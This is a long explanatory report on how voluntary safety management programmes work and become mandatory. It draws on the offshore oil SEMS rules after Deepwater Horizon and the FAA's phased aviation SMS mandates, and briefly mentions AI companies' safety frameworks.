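# Voluntary safety management programmes in regulated industries and how they become mandatory

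## What voluntary safety programmes are and why firms join them

A voluntary safety programme is a set of safety commitments that a firm may join, leave or ignore without breaking the law. Industries with rare but severe accidents, such as aviation, chemicals, offshore oil and nuclear power, have used these programmes for decades. In some of these industries, a government later imposed a mandate, a law or regulation that requires firms to have a safety programme. In others, the programme is still voluntary. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish their own safety frameworks, and since 2025 lawmakers have begun to require them.

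Regulators and AI companies therefore both have to ask when a voluntary programme works and when it must become law. The answer depends in good part on why firms join and what they can get away with after joining.

### Inside a safety management system

Most programmes of this kind call for some version of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing risks, checking that the controls work and assigning responsibility for them. An SMS gives the firm a way to notice that a pipe is too thin, for example, whereas a technical rule might specify how thick the pipe must be.

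The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides a safety management system (SMS) into four components. Safety policy is a written commitment that sets objectives and names the people responsible for meeting them. Safety risk management is the procedure for finding hazards and deciding what to do about them. Safety assurance is the continuing check that the controls work. Safety promotion covers training and telling staff what has changed and why. *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), an FAA guidance circular, shows how the components fit together by following one hazard report through a fictional company, Flyslow Aviation.

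An employee reports that the tool room has issued a technician with an uncalibrated tool. Staff report more when management's safety policy promises not to punish them for it, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The report is confidential but not anonymous. A trusted colleague knows who made it and can go back to them with questions, but keeps their name from the managers who must fix the problem.

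Flyslow looks through old audit records, interviews staff and finds that the tool room has switched from manual to computer tracking since the last audit. It treats the issuing of uncalibrated tools as a new hazard and begins risk management. The FAA defines risk as severity combined with likelihood, and its sample matrix has five grades of each. A catastrophic outcome counts as high risk even when it is remote, and as low risk only when it is extremely improbable. The tool room's manager rates the risk as moderate, because the technicians' tasks are critical and uncalibrated tools have gone out before. Managers and employee representatives then agree to audit the entries in the tracking software, check expiry dates at the start of each shift and put up signs reminding technicians to look at the calibration date. Before introducing these controls, they judge whether the remaining risk is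 acceptable.

Flyslow then returns to assurance. It sets an objective of issuing fewer uncalibrated tools, tracks the results, and closes the special audit after a set period with no repeats. For promotion, it discusses the subject at monthly staff meetings and puts up posters in the breakroom. If the problem had come back because staff were skipping the new checks, retraining might have been enough. If staff had been doing the checks and uncalibrated tools were still being issued, the checks would have been at fault and Flyslow would have had to return to risk management.

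Flyslow's own people estimate the likelihood, choose the controls and decide how much risk to accept. The FAA's rules specify what the process must achieve but not how. This lets firms of very different sizes use an SMS, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell a working SMS from one that exists only on paper.

### Who runs the programmes

The sponsor of a programme largely determines who checks the work, and what happens to a firm that does none.

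Some regulators run programmes themselves. The FAA acknowledges voluntary SMSs from repair stations, flight schools and other firms that its mandate does not cover, and the European Union runs the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme. Joining is optional, but the sponsor also has legal powers it could use.

Trade associations, whose members are competing firms, run other voluntary programmes, of which the chemical industry's Responsible Care is the best known. Such codes are rare. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had developed environmental codes. Associations depend on their members' dues, and a member that dislikes a code can quit.

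A standards body can also publish a standard and leave firms to adopt it. ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, had more than 300,000 adopters in 171 countries by 2018, according to Aragon-Correa, Marcus and Vogel's review of the management literature, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*. Sites are certified for their management systems, not their environmental results. Most studies in the review found that certified sites had emissions similar to or worse than those of uncertified sites.

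### Reasons for joining

A safety management system takes time and money, and under a voluntary programme no firm has to have one. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) assumes that rivals will undercut a firm that regulates itself out of kindness, so a programme needs some financial return to last.

Lenox stresses the benefit to the reputation that firms in an industry share. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one. After the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. A careful firm therefore gains little by improving alone and needs its competitors to improve as well. Nash adds that codes tend to appear in industries that sell mostly to other manufacturers, where the public sees the hazard but not the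 product. Drug companies had no plans for a code. Their products also kill people through side effects, but their customers feel the benefit directly.

Some firms join because of pressure from particular customers. About a third of the members of the American Textile Manufacturers Institute took part in its optional environmental programme, and they tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Membership can also help a firm defend itself in court after an accident. If it followed its industry's accepted practices, it can argue that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its record is below the norm. Regulators can offer participants enforcement relief, meaning reduced penalties or fewer inspections.

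Firms may also learn from one another. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, list the sharing of information and innovation among the advantages of signing an agreement. This should matter most where accidents are too rare for any single firm to learn enough from its own.

A firm may also join to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a technical director at the US home appliance association who thought "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

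### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

Several of these benefits, such as a better reputation and lighter regulation, also reach firms that free ride on others' effort by staying out of a programme or joining without doing the work. Members can do little about outsiders who free ride. As Lenox points out, US antitrust law stops members from collectively boycotting a competitor or charging it higher prices.

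Voluntary programmes can suffer from adverse selection. If membership reassures customers, courts and neighbours, the firms that want it most may be those with something to hide, and a programme without screening will admit them. Some clean firms then stay out because being associated with dirty firms could hurt them. Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, but four programmes are too few to confirm it.

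Moral hazard concerns what members do after joining. They already have the badge and gain little more from further spending on safety, so they slacken. Responsible Care, which let members monitor themselves for its first decade, is the usual example. The obvious remedy is to check members and expel the worst, but Aragon-Correa and colleagues note that organisers have little reason to expel anyone, because a voluntary programme usually depends on its membership numbers.

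### The threat of a law

Economists have developed the theory of regulatory threat, the prospect that a government will impose a mandate if voluntary effort falls short, mostly for pollution. A regulator can set a pollution target in tonnes and check whether firms meet it. Safety is harder to measure, so the results apply only loosely, but the basic reasoning does not depend on having such a target.

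Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with polluters under the threat of legislation. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and the firm generally cleans up more when legislation is more likely. With several firms, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked which firms would take part in a voluntary agreement if the alternative were a tax. In their simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units, and the regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If the firms miss the target, both pay a tax that leaves each with a profit of $64. If they split the cut equally, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. So one firm joins and the other free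 rides, because the joiner still earns more than it would under the tax.

With many firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members still gain from membership. In a larger group, some firm would be better off leaving, and in a smaller one, the agreement collapses and the tax is imposed. A programme can therefore survive free riding, but the total cost is higher than if every firm did a share, because a few firms do all the cutting. If the target is strict enough, it is also stable for no firm to join.

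There is some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues studied US releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the law did not then regulate. These releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found lower releases in states with proportionally more members. The proxy is rough, even with their statistical correction for the chance that pollution itself drives people to join such groups. The fall also began just as the federal government started requiring firms to disclose their releases, which was itself a light mandate.

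Voluntary programmes can also weaken the threat of regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Regulators have reason to worry about this, because a weak programme with full membership may remove the pressure that would have strengthened it. Firms also run a risk, which Lyon and Maxwell (2016) describe in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*. Regulators may demand more of firms that have already shown what they can do if the law comes anyway.

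### An invented example with ten firms

In a hypothetical industry, ten identical firms face a 60% chance of a mandate that would cost each of them 10. Joining a voluntary programme costs a firm 3, and if at least eight firms join, the chance of a mandate falls to 20%. A non-member then expects to pay 2 (20% of 10), while a member expects to pay 5 because it also pays for the programme. If fewer than eight join, a non-member expects to pay 6 and a member 9.

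Each firm's best choice depends on how many of the other nine are in.

| Other firms in the programme | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 9 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | Join |
| 8 or 9 | 5 | 2 | Stay out |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no firm gains by changing its choice alone. In the first, eight firms join. If one member left, only seven would remain, and its expected cost would rise from 5 to 6. The two outsiders each have an expected cost of 2, which would rise to 5 if they joined. In the second, nobody joins, because a lone volunteer's expected cost would rise from 6 to 9. Every firm is better off in the first outcome, but an industry that starts with no members cannot reach it one firm at a time. A large part of a trade association's role is to get eight firms to join at once.

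The threat of a mandate has to be large enough to make joining worthwhile. Each of the eight members spends 3 to keep the programme above its threshold and saves 4 as a result. If the programme instead cut the chance of a mandate from 30% to 10%, each member would save only 2, less than the 3 it spends, and the only stable outcome would be that nobody joins.

If only members receive a further benefit worth 4, perhaps a customer's contract or lighter inspection, each firm is better off joining whatever the others do. A firm that joins alone expects to pay 5 instead of 6, and a firm that joins nine others expects to pay 1 instead of 2, so all ten join.

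Members-only rewards like these are among Lenox's remedies for free riding, but they make cheating more attractive. If nobody checks, a firm can join, skip the work and still collect the benefit, ending up 2 ahead while an honest member ends up 1 behind. Cheating therefore saves 3. If the only punishment is expulsion, which takes away the benefit of 4, audits must catch more than three in four cheats to make honest work the better choice. A regulator that could add a fine of 8 would need to catch just over one in four. Trade associations generally cannot impose such fines, because fines among competitors raise antitrust concerns.

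## Offshore oil and gas: a voluntary standard and the 2010 rule

A safety programme for offshore oil and gas operations in US federal waters was voluntary for 17 years. The oil industry wrote it as a standard, and the regulator promoted that standard instead of issuing a rule. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the regulator made the standard legally binding.

### A standard instead of a rule

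Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling with rules that dealt mostly with equipment. In 1990 the Marine Board of the National Research Council found that this approach had forced companies into a "compliance mentality", according to a history by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the current regulator. Companies that concentrated on meeting the rules were poor at finding risks the rules left out.

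In July 1991 MMS put forward the idea of a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), the offshore version of an SMS. It was aimed at operators, the companies that hold the leases, which usually hire a drilling contractor to supply the rig and much of the crew. The operators asked for a chance to develop the idea themselves and show that they would adopt it without a rule.

The oil and gas industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), worked with the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) on a standard and published it in May 1993 as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). Its twelve elements include analysing hazards, reviewing changes to equipment or procedures before making them ("management of change"), keeping critical equipment sound ("mechanical integrity"), training staff, investigating incidents and auditing the programme itself.

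RP 75 gave operators wide discretion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a federal investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, points out that the standard lists what operators "should" do, not what they "shall" do. It calls for reducing the likelihood or consequences of an accident "where unacceptable" but gives no measure of acceptable risk, so each operator sets its own. API also drew on its earlier standard for preventing catastrophic releases of toxic and explosive material, but RP 75 covers offshore safety and environmental protection in general and does not keep that specific purpose.

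In June 1994 MMS promised not to regulate for two years while it watched how many operators adopted RP 75, with the implied threat that it might regulate afterwards. *New slant on safety* (Oil & Gas Journal) reported that a January 1996 survey representing 95% of operators and 99% of production found the industry "well on their way" to having programmes. *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (Minerals Management Service, 1996) explained that MMS nevertheless extended the trial for a year because it had seen plenty of plans but too little evidence that offshore crews were using them.

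In August 1997 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) announced in *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) that the programme would stay voluntary for as long as the agency saw satisfactory effort across the industry. By then MMS had three annual surveys, interviews with 20 companies and answers to its inspectors' questions about the programme offshore. It expected some operators to stay out and to perform worse as a result. It planned to rank all operators, review each one every year, consider past performance when setting civil penalties and publish the penalty cases it settled. Operators with a full programme and a good record could ask to comply with particular rules in other ways.

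These measures rewarded or punished operators for their results. MMS could not penalise an operator for having no programme, and it reviewed programmes in depth only at companies that volunteered. This left a wide enforcement gap between what the programme promised and what anyone could check or penalise.

### The fall in participation

The best-known participation figures come from *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule issued by BOEMRE, the agency that briefly succeeded MMS. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production reported having a programme, but by 2006 the figure was about 60%. In 2009, 54% of operators had one, and some of those programmes covered only part of RP 75.

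The 1998 figure is a share of production, and BOEMRE's wording suggests that the 2006 figure is too, but the 2009 figure is a share of companies. The two measures can differ greatly offshore. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) describes a voluntary scheme for sharing incident data whose members account for 92% of production but only a small share of the companies working offshore. The 54% of operators with programmes in 2009 may therefore have produced much more than 54% of the oil and gas, and participation by production may not have fallen after 2006.

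The drop from 98% to 60% looks more serious, but BOEMRE gave no reason for it. One possibility is that the threat of a rule had faded. MMS settled the question in 1997, and API's surveys of adoption ended the following year. At a 2003 meeting, MMS said it saw no need for a mandate, according to the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009), the two trade groups that represented nearly all producers in the Gulf of Mexico. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms do less when legislation becomes less likely. However, there are no yearly figures for 1998 to 2006 to show whether the drop followed these events.

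The 1998 figure may also have been too high. It came from a survey in which companies reported on themselves, and in the same rule BOEMRE calls the data that industry submitted voluntarily "incomplete and unverified". MMS began reviewing each operator's progress in 1997, and it may have found fewer working programmes that way than companies reported in the surveys.

A third possibility is that production shifted towards smaller operators. BOEMRE assumed that every high-activity operator already had a programme in 2010, so the operators without one would have been small or medium-sized. If their share of production had grown, coverage would have fallen without anyone dropping a programme. But they seem unlikely to have produced 40% of the oil in 2006, so either some large operators adopted programmes after 2006 or the figures are not comparable.

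### Rulemaking before the disaster

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) began to move towards a mandate in May 2006, four years before Deepwater Horizon. In *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (2006), it asked for comments on whether to keep the programme voluntary, require four elements of it (hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity), or require a full system.

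MMS had studied 310 incidents from 2003 and 2004, in which 13 people died and 97 were injured. A weakness in at least one of the four elements had contributed to most of the incidents. MMS also reported that 1,376 of 1,381 citations, or 99.6%, related to the four elements. The citation figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because MMS counted only citations for unsafe work, unsafe equipment and failure to protect people from hazards, and nearly any such citation could be traced to one of the four elements.

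In the notice, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) also suggested a pilot scheme in which a few companies with outstanding records would run a full SEMS and face far fewer detailed rules. MMS wanted to learn whether it could audit such systems and whether they suited the whole industry. In June 2009, the agency's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* reported that the notice had drawn only eight comments and proposed to require the four elements.

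Most commenters on the 2009 proposal wanted the programme to stay voluntary. At a public workshop that September, a speaker for the Offshore Operators Committee compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and costly to recover from. The committee and API made a more careful case in a joint letter.

The letter pointed out that, on MMS's own data, the rate of recordable and lost-workday cases had fallen from 3.39 in 1996 to 0.64 in 2008, a drop of more than 80%. The trade groups credited voluntary programmes. But if BOEMRE's figures are even roughly right, the share of production under a programme fell while injuries were falling, so something else must have accounted for much of the improvement.

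The trade groups also looked at the 33 accident investigations that MMS had used to justify the rule, 14 of which involved a loss of well control. They argued in their letter that a mandatory SEMS would hardly have changed these 14 cases, because companies and the regulator already scrutinised well control closely. They added that the existing layers of protection had "worked exceptionally well" and let crews evacuate safely.

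Their last argument was that compulsory programmes turn into paperwork. They said that companies with good programmes would have to rewrite them to fit the rule, and that writing a detailed plan would not make other companies more careful. Later audits gave some support to this worry.

### What BP had in place

BP, one of the largest operators in the Gulf, sent its own comments on 14 September 2009. Morrison (2009), its vice president for production there, wrote that BP's Operating Management System already included every element MMS was proposing. BP opposed "extensive, prescriptive regulations" and suggested instead a short rule that would have required all operators to have a programme in line with RP 75.

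BP objected mainly to the checks. It wanted to drop the section on selecting contractors and the duty to notify MMS before an audit, and proposed that MMS see audit reports during inspections or on request. If the agency insisted on a wholly new rule, BP wanted companies to certify that their programmes contained the required elements.

Seven months later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, and the oil spill did severe environmental damage.

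BP had developed its management system after an earlier disaster at its Texas City refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP was still introducing the system while it planned and drilled the Macondo well, and that the well did not benefit from it. BP did not carry out its own process for assessing major accident risks there. The system called for contracts and linking documents that would extend it to hired rigs, but BP did not put these in place. The risk matrix for the well covered problems such as stuck pipe and lost drilling fluid, but not a blowout.

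Transocean also had strict risk policies but did not apply them to the rig or the well. Its safety-critical procedures dealt with personal injuries and fairly minor spills. The rig was already subject to a safety management mandate, because Transocean had duties under the International Safety Management Code, which makes safety management compulsory for international shipping. An appendix to the U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report gives examples of Transocean's failures to comply with the Code.

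A rule that only required BP to have a safety management system would probably have changed little at Macondo, because BP could have certified that it had one. A mandate might have helped if someone had compared BP's documents with the work on the rig and had the power to stop that work. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) attributes offshore accidents both to missing elements of a safety management system and to a failure to carry them out diligently. A legal duty to have a system addresses the missing elements, but only inspection or audit can show whether a company is carrying out the ones it has.

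### The October 2010 rule

BOEMRE published the final rule on 15 October 2010, less than six months after the blowout. The rule made all of RP 75 mandatory, which the 2009 proposal had not done. It has 13 elements because it includes the standard's general section on management's responsibilities. Respondents had asked for the full standard in five comments, and a 1996 law directs federal agencies to use private standards where they can. BOEMRE also cited Deepwater Horizon as a reminder of the risks, while noting that investigators had not yet established the cause.

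The rulemaking began before the disaster, but the disaster probably decided its outcome. MMS had gone 19 years without turning its original idea into a rule, and most of the industry was still opposed in 2009.

Commenters claimed that a voluntary programme was enough. BOEMRE cited participation figures in reply, arguing that not every operator had adopted a programme and that only a requirement could ensure they all did. It also rejected a mandate for poor performers alone, arguing that past performance was not the only guide to risk. Commenters also claimed that a mandatory programme would not prevent more accidents than a voluntary one. BOEMRE answered that human factors, not equipment failure, lay behind most incidents between 2000 and 2009. This shows that there were problems for management systems to fix, but not that making the systems compulsory would fix them.

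BOEMRE's cost estimates show where it expected the rule to make a difference.

| Operator's level of activity | One-time cost with no programme | One-time cost with a partial programme | Annual upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None expected, as all had programmes | None expected | $1,665,000 |
| Moderate | $365,000 | $100,000 | $225,000 |
| Low | $147,000 | $43,000 | $80,000 |

The most active operators had nothing to set up. For the others, hazard analysis was the largest single expense, at $98,000 for a moderately active operator starting from nothing. Requiring a programme would therefore bring in smaller companies, while the effect on a company like BP would depend on enforcement. BOEMRE (2011) explained in a speech that the agency waited a year before enforcing the rule because many operators had so much to do.

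The rule also made operators responsible for ensuring that contractors work in line with the operator's programme. BOEMRE rejected commenters' argument that it had no authority to require a SEMS on mobile drilling rigs, which operators neither own nor run. RP 75 already covered contractors, but BP had not extended its system to the hired rig at Macondo, and the regulator had no rule requiring it to.

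### Penalties and audits

Under the mandate, the regulator can cite an operator for a faulty programme, impose civil penalties or disqualify it from operating offshore. If an operator found deficiencies in its own scheduled audit and reported all of them with a timetable for fixing them, BOEMRE would take this into account before issuing a citation.

The 2010 rule let an operator's own staff carry out these audits. A second rule, known as SEMS II, ended this in April 2013. It required audits by a third party (neither the operator nor the regulator) accredited by a body that BSEE has approved. SEMS II also gave every worker, including contractors' staff, the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger. Operators had to make clear who held final authority on a facility and involve employees in developing the programme.

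The current requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, which lists 17 elements. An accredited auditor must examine each programme within two years of its start and every three years after that. The operator sends BSEE its audit plan at least 30 days before each audit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator must submit the findings and a corrective action plan that names the people responsible for each correction. BSEE can reject the plan, visit the facility to check the work or order another audit at the operator's expense.

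The industry still plays a large part in this arrangement. The leader of the audit team must have no affiliation with the operator, but the operator's employees can make up the rest of the team. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry set up within API after the disaster, wrote the criteria for auditors and audits.

In 2012 a National Academies committee recommended audits by trained company employees who were independent of the facilities they examined, because it thought companies would be more likely to act on findings they regarded as their own. BSEE chose outside auditors instead, and the National Academies presumed this was because the public would trust them more. The committee also advised BSEE to employ qualified auditors itself, but BSEE had not yet built up such a group by the time of the 2023 report.

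BSEE analyses the audits every three years and has published four analyses. After the third cycle, which ended by June 2020, it concluded that operators had mostly put the basics of a SEMS in place but did not apply it consistently. It saw better corrective action plans as the key to improvement, because operators tended to treat symptoms rather than causes. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* recommends that every plan include steps to identify why the operator had not fully implemented its system. The National Academies also found that the industry had made progress by the third cycle, but that commitment varied across it.

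The U.S. Chemical Safety Board was harsher in 2016. It concluded from BSEE's audit findings that a culture of minimal compliance persisted in the Gulf, a complaint much like the Marine Board's in 1990. In its view, the rule requires operators to complete activities, such as a hazard analysis, but does not require them to reduce risk as a result. The Chemical Safety Board preferred the British regulators' approach, under which a company must produce a "safety case" showing that it has reduced its major risks as low as reasonably practicable. The U.S. rule sets no such goal, and the regulator does not have to review an operator's analysis of major hazards before dangerous work begins.

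Injury rates cannot show whether the 2010 rule improved safety. BSEE reports a general fall in injuries and incidents since 2010, but the injury rate had already fallen by more than 80% in the 12 years to 2008, while the programme was voluntary. These rates also mostly reflect everyday accidents. Blowouts on the scale of Macondo are so rare that several years without one provide little evidence of whether the rule has made them less likely.

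Some parts of the system depend on workers feeling free to speak up. The National Academies called the mandate potentially the most significant safety reform after Macondo, but was concerned about whether offshore workers felt able to stop work or report problems without reprisal. BSEE says that stronger protection for whistleblowers would need an act of Congress. The offshore industry lacks the legal protections that airlines and their employees have for reporting safety problems.

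### The edition that has the force of law

The 2010 rule made RP 75 compulsory through incorporation by reference, in which a regulation adopts a named edition of a private standard and gives it the force of law. US regulators widely use this method, which saves them from writing detailed rules themselves and draws on the industry's technical knowledge. BSEE's offshore rules incorporated 125 standards before their latest update.

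Only the edition named in the rule is legally binding, so when API revises a standard, the old version remains law until BSEE publishes a new rule, usually after inviting public comment. This prevents a trade association from changing federal law by editing its own document, but it also means the law lags behind the current standard. In 2010, BOEMRE adopted the third edition of RP 75, from May 2004. API issued a fourth in December 2019, with 14 elements built around commitment, risk management, human performance and continual improvement.

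The law still cites the third edition of RP 75, from 2004. In June 2026 BSEE (2026) adopted 23 additional standards and updated 40 others, effective 10 August, but RP 75 was not among them. Commenters pointed out that about 20 of the standards BSEE did consider had newer editions or replacements. BSEE declined to adopt these because it had not proposed them and the public had not had a chance to comment. Commenters also asked for yearly updates. BSEE said it tried to issue updates continuously but would not commit to a schedule.

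BSEE has given operators a partial way round the delay by saying it will consider proposals to adjust their programmes in line with the fourth edition. Operators that prefer the 2004 text can keep to it.

BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* lists a planned rule, SEMS III, that would adopt the fourth edition, revise the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems. The agenda also includes a proposal that would make all future offshore regulations expire five years after they take effect unless the Interior Department extends them. If the department adopts that proposal first, the new SEMS requirements could lapse without anyone deciding to repeal them.

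## Airline safety management systems and the FAA rules

US aviation regulators have made safety management systems (SMS) compulsory in stages, by type of firm. Airlines have had to run an SMS since 2018, charter operators and large aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to adopt one, and repair stations can still choose whether to have one. The offshore rule of 2010, by contrast, covered every operator at once. Aviation's slower approach makes it possible to see what different kinds of firm did while SMS was voluntary for them.

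### The pilot project and the airline rule

The FAA started a pilot project for safety management systems (SMSs) in 2007, mainly for airlines. It followed a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards. ICAO published the framework in a separate volume, Annex 19, in 2013. Under the annex, each member state must write its own regulations requiring SMSs for its international airlines, manufacturers, maintenance firms and several other groups.

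The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot issue rules, first recommended safety management systems (SMSs) in 1997, mostly for shipping. Between 2007 and 2021 it made 18 recommendations about SMSs in aviation, eight of them to the FAA, according to the FAA's 2024 final rule, *Safety Management Systems*.

In July 2009 the FAA asked for comments on requiring an SMS across most of the industry, including charter operators, repair stations and flight schools. It also set up an advisory committee of companies and trade associations, which recommended phasing in the requirement. In the same year, most commenters on a much narrower mandate for offshore oil and gas opposed it. Airlines had less reason to object, since many flew to countries that were adopting the ICAO framework and would probably have needed an SMS anyway.

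In August 2010 Congress passed an Act directing the FAA to require every airline to have an SMS. The Act followed the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop, which stalled near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning, and the Act dealt largely with pilots' training, experience and fatigue.

To meet the deadlines in the Act, the FAA put the other groups aside and in March 2011 withdrew the 2009 notice that had covered them. The airline rule, issued in January 2015, created Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, which still contains the SMS requirements, and gave airlines about three years to comply. By 2018 every airline had an SMS that the FAA had accepted.

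### The 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 rule

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international review of the aircraft's flight control system recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a safety function, such as an SMS, independent of their design staff. In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require an SMS of any company that holds both the design approval and the production approval for an aircraft, engine or propeller. A committee that included manufacturers had recommended a similar requirement in 2014, but the FAA had not acted on it.

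The Act gave manufacturers until the end of 2024 to adopt an SMS, but the FAA published its rule only in April 2024 and gave them until May 2027. The FAA also used its general powers to include two groups that the Act did not mention, charter operators and commercial air tour operators. Charter operators include air ambulances and small cargo carriers, because the FAA's charter rules cover commuter and on-demand flights.

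| Group | Number of firms | Deadline for an SMS | What the FAA checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | All | 2018 | Accepted each original SMS, now inspects |
| Manufacturers | About 65 | May 2027 | Approves a plan, then inspects |
| Charter operators | About 1,850 | May 2027 | Receives a declaration, then inspects |
| Air tours without a charter certificate | About 700 | May 2027 | Receives a declaration, then inspects |
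| Repair stations | None required | None | Oversees those that volunteer |

The rule also added duties for everyone under Part 5. A firm that finds a hazard outside its control must notify whoever is best placed to deal with it. Every firm's safety policy must include a code of ethics that puts safety first, and its confidential reporting system must let employees report without fear of reprisal.

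### Who took part before the mandate

When the airline rule came out in 2015, the FAA turned the pilot project into the SMS Voluntary Program, for firms outside the mandate. By 31 October 2023 it had 72 participants: 45 charter operators, 24 repair stations, two pilot schools and a training centre. About 1,850 charter operators were eligible, so about 2.4% of them had joined. By comparison, 54% of offshore oil and gas operators had a safety management programme in 2009, the year before the offshore mandate.

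The 2.4% understates how many charter operators had an SMS. Some airlines had extended theirs to cover their charter flights, and other operators had bought a system from a private provider or built their own. Phoenix Air Group, a charter company that opposed the FAA's proposal, already had a third-party SMS that it said met the ICAO standard. The National Business Aviation Association described voluntary adoption as common among charter operators (NBAA, 2024). The offshore figure of 54% counted any programme that an operator reported, while the 2.4% counted only those in the FAA's scheme, which explains part of the gap.

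Very few charter operators wanted the FAA's version of a safety management system. The pilot project was not really meant for them, and the National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents many charter companies, complained that nobody had run one for small operators.

Airlines and charter operators also faced different threats of regulation. From August 2010 airlines knew that a mandate was coming, and joining the pilot let them build a system with the FAA's help before the law required one. Charter operators faced the same prospect in 2009, but a mandate became less likely when the FAA withdrew its notice, and the agency did not formally propose one for them until January 2023. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, legislation was almost certain for airlines and fairly unlikely for charter operators.

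The size of operators was also an issue. About 59% of charter operators have fewer than ten employees, and 15% have just one. The FAA estimated that an operator with one to nine aircraft would pay between $8,100 and $41,180 to set up an SMS and between $4,730 and $42,580 a year to run it. The FAA calculated the annual figures by multiplying the number of aircraft by the same average cost, about $4,700, for companies of every size. This method would not reveal any fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small firms. LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance operator, thought there were such costs and put its own costs at about three times the FAA's estimate.

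The FAA offers volunteers rather little in return. *Safety Management System (SMS)*, the FAA's page for prospective volunteers, lists customers' confidence, easier recruitment and eligibility for certain contracts. These benefits may be useful to large companies that bid for such contracts or fly abroad, but they are worth much less to a pilot with one aircraft and regular local customers.

### The FAA's accident analysis

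The FAA based part of its case for the 2024 mandate on accident records. Charter operators had 215 accidents between 2015 and 2019, which killed 121 people. After reviewing the causes, the FAA judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of these accidents, each of which involved deaths or serious injuries. It made the same judgement about four of 33 air tour accidents and 11 accidents that involved aircraft design or production.

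The FAA's analysts knew how each accident had ended when they made this judgement. To prevent one, an operator would have had to spot the hazard beforehand among many others, choose a control that worked and make sure its staff used it. Almost any accident with an organisational cause looks preventable by a system for finding organisational problems. The FAA acknowledged that the chance of an SMS preventing these accidents was uncertain, and did not estimate it.

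When the FAA extended its search to 2020 and 2021, it found nine more charter accidents that an SMS might have prevented. One was the helicopter crash at Calabasas, California, that killed nine people in January 2020. The NTSB had listed the lack of use and oversight of the company's SMS as a contributing factor. Like BP at Macondo, the company already had an SMS but did not use it properly.

Critics asked whether any study showed that SMSs reduce accidents. The FAA acknowledged "the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS" but argued that a firm that finds hazards early can deal with them before they cause an accident. It also had a few reports from volunteers. One company said its managers now took formal action on high-risk problems within hours and on low-risk ones in less than 90 days. Another reported a substantial drop in the main categories of risk it tracked.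 These firms chose to join and may have been unusually careful to begin with.

Aviation Safety Solutions, a consultancy that supported the rule, told the FAA that business aircraft operators at the highest stage of a private safety standard had gone 20 years without a fatal accident. The FAA could not confirm the figure. Reaching that stage takes years of effort, so these operators would probably have had good records without the standard.

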